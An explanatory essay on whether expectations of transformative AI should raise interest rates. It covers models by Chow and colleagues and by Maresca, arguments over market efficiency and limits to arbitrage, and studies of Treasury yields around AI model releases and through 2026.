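The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes an objection from Nicholas Decker. Growth can mean more of the same goods, but also better or entirely new ones. If a dollar will buy much better things in the future, people have a reason to save it. Someone who expected doctors to start selling a cure for ageing in 2040, for example, would want to have money then. The approach of AI might therefore raise saving and lower interest rates.

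Decker's example is television sets, which have become both cheaper and better. This example is weaker for inflation-linked bonds, because statisticians try to count a better set at the same price as a price cut. To the extent that they succeed, the bond pays out less money and its owner gains nothing extra from the improvement. Statisticians would find it harder to account for a cure for ageing, because there is no earlier price to compare it with.

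Chow and colleagues concede much of this. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however much people consume. Aligned AI would then leave real rates unchanged, as it would if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases. But many investors think of AI mainly as a source of growth, and whether their expectations would raise rates depends on what they expect to be able to buy.

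### A race to be rich before AI arrives

In a model by Maresca (2025), AI raises interest rates far more than Chow and colleagues expected. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, published a year before the model in which AI lowers rates, assumes that transformative AI takes over all human work and that the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the main case, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more of that labour.

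Every household therefore saves to get ahead of the others before that day. Since they all start equal and save the same amount, they give up consumption without getting ahead.

Maresca ran the model with Cotra's timelines and with shorter ones from Metaculus, a forecasting website:

| Timelines | Competition for AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
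| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |

The one-year rate barely moves without competition, because AI is unlikely to arrive within any particular year. When households compete, even a small chance of arrival affects the rate, since a household with too little saved when AI arrives loses its share of all future wages.

More saving normally lowers interest rates. It does lower the return on capital here, because each additional machine or factory produces less than the one before. But capital now has a second use, as a claim on AI labour, and bonds do not. Nobody will lend money at interest unless the interest makes up for the claim they give up. Roughly:

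interest on bonds = productive return on capital + value of the claim on AI labour

The last term grows with the chance that AI arrives soon and with the wages at stake. It can keep the interest rate high while the productive return on capital falls.

Maresca admits that some of the results are extreme. Households at first save about 80% of the economy's output, which no real population would do. A less obvious weakness is that only capital, such as factories, earns a household a share of AI labour, so someone with a million dollars in government bonds gets none. If bonds also earned a share, they would have to pay the same return as capital, and the rush to save would push both returns down. The rates of 10% to 16% therefore depend on bondholders getting no share when AI arrives, and Maresca gives no particular reason why they wouldn't.

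## Are low interest rates evidence against early AI, or another market mistake?

Low interest rates are evidence against early AI only if bond investors have thought about the question and traded on their answers. Chow and colleagues allow two explanations for the low rates, that AI is distant or that the market is making a huge mistake, and they lean towards the first. If the market is mistaken, people who know better can make a lot of money.

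### The case for trusting bond prices

A trader who sees a wrong price can profit by trading until it is right, so Chow and colleagues treat market efficiency as a sensible starting assumption. They give two examples of investors working out unannounced facts. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the contractor responsible before anyone had published definitive information. In 1954, after news of American hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, correctly concluded from these prices that the bombs contained lithium, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper.

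In both cases, though, some people already knew the answer or had good reason to suspect it, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues also list tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work, so they have no comparable success to cite over a 30-year horizon.

They also argue that the prize is too big for traders to ignore. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond loses a percentage of its value roughly equal to its duration, which is about the average number of years until it pays out. Privately held US Treasury bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years. If rates rose by three points, roughly what Cotra's timelines imply, their owners would lose:

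3 × 4% × $17 trillion ≈ $2 trillion

Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of that. If only long-term rates rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which the authors round down to $1 trillion. Traders could earn some of this as profit by selling the bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later at a lower price.

The $1 trillion is what bondholders would lose. Traders could not hope to gain that much, because short sellers push the price down as they sell and only the first would get the full benefit. But even a small fraction of that sum would tempt a hedge fund, so anyone who thinks the market is wrong has to explain why nobody has made the trade.

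### Who gets paid for correcting the price?

Perhaps traders had not considered advanced AI. Commenters on the post argued that a price can reflect only what traders have thought about, and they doubted that any trading firm had a probability of explosive growth or extinction in its spreadsheets. One asked whether Bloomberg had run any opinion pieces on the subject. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix that Chow and colleagues posted separately, blamed incentives, saying that clients pay analysts to find shares that will go up, not to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings.

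Several commenters compared this with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. American share prices kept setting records until 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan. This is a good example of investors failing to react to public evidence about something outside their experience. But the mistake lasted only weeks, and prices then fell very fast. Low interest rates could be explained the same way only if investors had overlooked AI for years.

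A defender of the market can reply that most traders don't need to have thought about AI. A few well-informed ones with enough money would do, as they presumably did with lithium. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that these few would not bother to trade, even if they were certain. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis.)

Suppose a contract costs $20 and pays $100 once the 30-year real interest rate reaches 6%. An investor is sure that AI will transform the world within five years, and that money will then be useless to her because she will be either dead or enormously rich. If rates reach 6% only a few days before that, the $100 is worth nothing to her. She could sell the contract earlier, but the buyer would have the same problem, and whoever owns it at the end is left "holding the bag", as commenters put it. The contract is worth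 buying only if other people change their minds early enough for her to enjoy the money. If she puts the chance of that at 10%, the contract is worth $10 to her, so she won't pay $20 for it. She would buy it if she put the chance at 50%, because it would then be worth $50 to her.

Her decision therefore depends on how much warning she expects everyone else to get, and hardly at all on how sure she is about AI. This is a limit to arbitrage, a reason traders who see a wrong price may be unable to profit from it or correct it. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They accept that the bet fails if misaligned AI takes over overnight, but they think an investor who refuses to bet for that reason must believe in a very sudden takeover and have little faith in markets. They also warn that rates could fall before they rise, forcing her to close her position at a loss.

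Jakob replies that a gradual arrival is not enough, because rates would still rise only if many people saved less. The world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion, and people save between a quarter and a third of world income each year. He estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change their saving habits. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of upper-middle-class households in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

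Jakob's argument assumes that money is worthless after transformative AI. A reader named Carl objected that many investors who expect it soon think property rights may well survive, and that they were already betting on AI through shares because the returns were better. Jakob agreed, and edited his post to say that he had only adopted Chow and colleagues' assumption for the sake of argument. Carl also said, from talking to investors, that most of them did not expect AI to advance explosively, and that those who did had too little money to set prices even for chipmakers. If so, Chow and colleagues were right about what the market believed in 2023, but interest rates weren't needed to find that out, and the belief may have been no better informed than anyone else's.

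Chow and colleagues' best answer to the "holding the bag" problem is that believers can borrow. Someone who expects to be dead or rich before a loan falls due gains by spending the money now, whether or not the market corrects itself. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists borrow to pay for AI safety research. Carl mentions that the believers he knows like cheap 30-year mortgages.

This shows that a believer can gain from low rates, but not that she can raise them. Banks limit what people can borrow against their income and property, and even a billionaire who spends an extra $1 billion a year makes no visible difference to rates. If 50 million people each saved $20,000 less in a year, world saving would fall by $1 trillion, or only 3% to 4%. So a small group of people could be right about AI and act sensibly on it without changing the interest rate.

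### From one chipmaker to all government debt

Gwern does not seem to have written about the interest-rate argument. A commenter in the debate quoted him calling the coronavirus "x-risk on easy mode", since respected people had warned of a pandemic for decades. But that passage is about how slowly societies respond to danger. Other people connect GPT-3 with the bond market, and the two cases are not very similar.

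It should be harder for investors to misprice long-term interest rates than a single company. In 2020 they underestimated the future profits of one company, then worth $209 billion. Privately held Treasury bonds were worth about 80 times as much in 2023, and pension funds, banks and governments around the world trade them. A wrong long-term interest rate would also distort the price of nearly everything else.

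Such a mistake might also be harder to correct. A buyer of Nvidia's shares who was right about scaling had to wait about three years. Someone who is right about growth in the 2040s may have to wait until then, and few fund managers have clients that patient. Many people watch the bond market, but that doesn't help if they are watching for other things. Bond traders study inflation and central banks because those determine their results this year.

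The claim that nobody had thought about AI was plausible in January 2023 but is much less plausible now. Andrews and Farboodi cite several 2026 papers by economists who disagree about how AI affects bond yields. They also cite a Barron's article in which a Federal Reserve official warns that AI could cause stagflation (high inflation with weak growth). If rates had been low only because investors were ignoring AI, they should have risen as investors began to pay attention.

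### What yields do when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether bond investors react to AI news. They measured how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. The fall tended to start two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some of the models.

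With so few releases, the fall could be a coincidence. To check, the authors drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, counting 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%. When they instead shifted the yields in time and left the release dates alone, the figures were 8% and 15%. This is reasonable evidence of a reaction, but it depends a good deal on the choice of window.

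The evidence is firmer for releases that looked like good news about AI progress. Near 17 of the release dates, forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer, and near the other 13 they moved it further away. Nearly all of the fall in yields came around the first group. The random dates matched that fall only 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. The result does not depend on any single release, such as GPT-4, which launched four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Nvidia's share price did nothing very unusual around either group.

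So yields fell when AI seemed to be coming sooner, although they should rise according to Chow and colleagues' theory. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 and assumed the theory was correct. On that assumption, the fall in yields meant that investors had come to expect slower growth, or to think "doom" and "bliss" less likely. The model cannot distinguish between the two because money is useless after either.

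In the 2026 version, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. It is hard to believe that investors cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points during an AI boom. The second figure is no easier to accept. Investors would have had to start with an annual chance of doom or bliss of at least 2.93%, but real rates at the end of 2022 were already lower than Chow and colleagues' model predicts without AI.

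The paper also tests whether changes in the perceived chance of doom or bliss could fully explain the fall in yields. Either outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds worthless. If investors merely thought such an outcome less likely, the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked one that pay out on the same date should rise by the same percentage. Ordinary long-term bonds rose more, so something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation. But the difference is only marginally significant, and a lower perceived chance of doom or bliss could still explain part of the fall.

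Other economists think yields fell because the AI news was good. In Maresca's model, described earlier, AI enriches shareholders at the expense of the people who set the price of safe bonds. Ricardo Caballero, an economist whom Andrews and Farboodi cite, argues that the gains go to wealthy households, who save most of them and so push rates down. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that faster growth raises tax revenue a lot but spending only slightly, which makes the government better able to pay its debts. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully took this into account.

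Kung and colleagues' explanation is the easiest of these to test. If government bonds had become safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases that looked like good news. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear drop in the price of five-year insurance, even though five-year yields fell.

Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anybody can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's account. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were so few releases in each group.

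These results make it less likely that bond investors have ignored AI. They also somewhat support Maresca's point that rates can be low even when investors expect transformative AI soon.

### Real yields since 2022

Real yields have risen outside these windows. The 10-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 10-year yield averaged 2.18% in June 2026 and 2.78% in October, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that it had reached 2.91% by 2 December. For the 30-year yield, the closest recent figure is the average for all inflation-linked Treasury bonds with more than ten years to run, which was 2.59% on 2 April 2026, according to FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*.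 That average has probably risen since, along with the 10-year yield.

Anyone who followed Chow and colleagues' advice to bet on higher rates has therefore made money. They suggested selling short a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years. A rise in yields of one percentage point, roughly what had happened by April, would have cut the fund's price by about 20%. The short seller also owes the bonds' payments but earns interest on the cash from the sale, and the two probably nearly cancelled out. If long-term yields have by now risen as much as the 10-year yield, the gain is about 26%.

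That is a decent return over almost four years, though far below the paper's estimate of 60% for a three-point rise. That estimate is too high, because a bond loses less with each further rise in rates. The true figure would be nearer 45%. Nvidia's shares rose almost ninefold over roughly the same period, so Carl's friends were right to prefer shares.

A profit on the bet does not show that AI caused it. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September 2026 was mostly in real yields, which rules out higher expected inflation as the main cause. The housing economist Tom Lawler attributes much of the year's rise to higher expected short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Investors might expect higher short-term rates because AI spending is heating up the economy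 and the Federal Reserve has to restrain it, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

Halperin thinks AI is part of the explanation. In September 2026 he told Roytburg that real rates had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because the big technology companies were spending around 2% of GDP a year on data centres and other equipment. Companies that borrow to build push up interest rates whether or not savers expect to become rich. But the size of the rise depends heavily on the starting date. The 10-year real yield was below −1% in March 2022, and about two-thirds of its climb from there to 2.91% was over by the end of that year, a month after ChatGPT came out. Chow and colleagues do not attribute that part to AI, which leaves about 1.3 points for AI and all other causes since then to explain.

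Halperin does not believe that investors expect explosive growth. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so the 10% annual growth that some AI executives talk about would mean real rates near 10%. The survey evidence in his own paper shows a weaker link, but even that implies that a jump in growth from 2% to 10% would add more than four points to real rates, over three times their rise since 2022. He took the fall in yields around model releases as a sign that investors had on average been disappointed. In a survey he helped to run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. For the next five years, he forecast something like the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

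Corporate spending suggests higher expectations for AI than interest rates do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies invested in 2025, which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. Companies that spend this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In the Wachters' model, such spending makes sense only if the companies expect a large but very uncertain boom in productivity. But bondholders may not share the expectations of these companies' managers, and some of the managers may not fully share them either, if they are spending mainly because they fear falling behind the other four companies.
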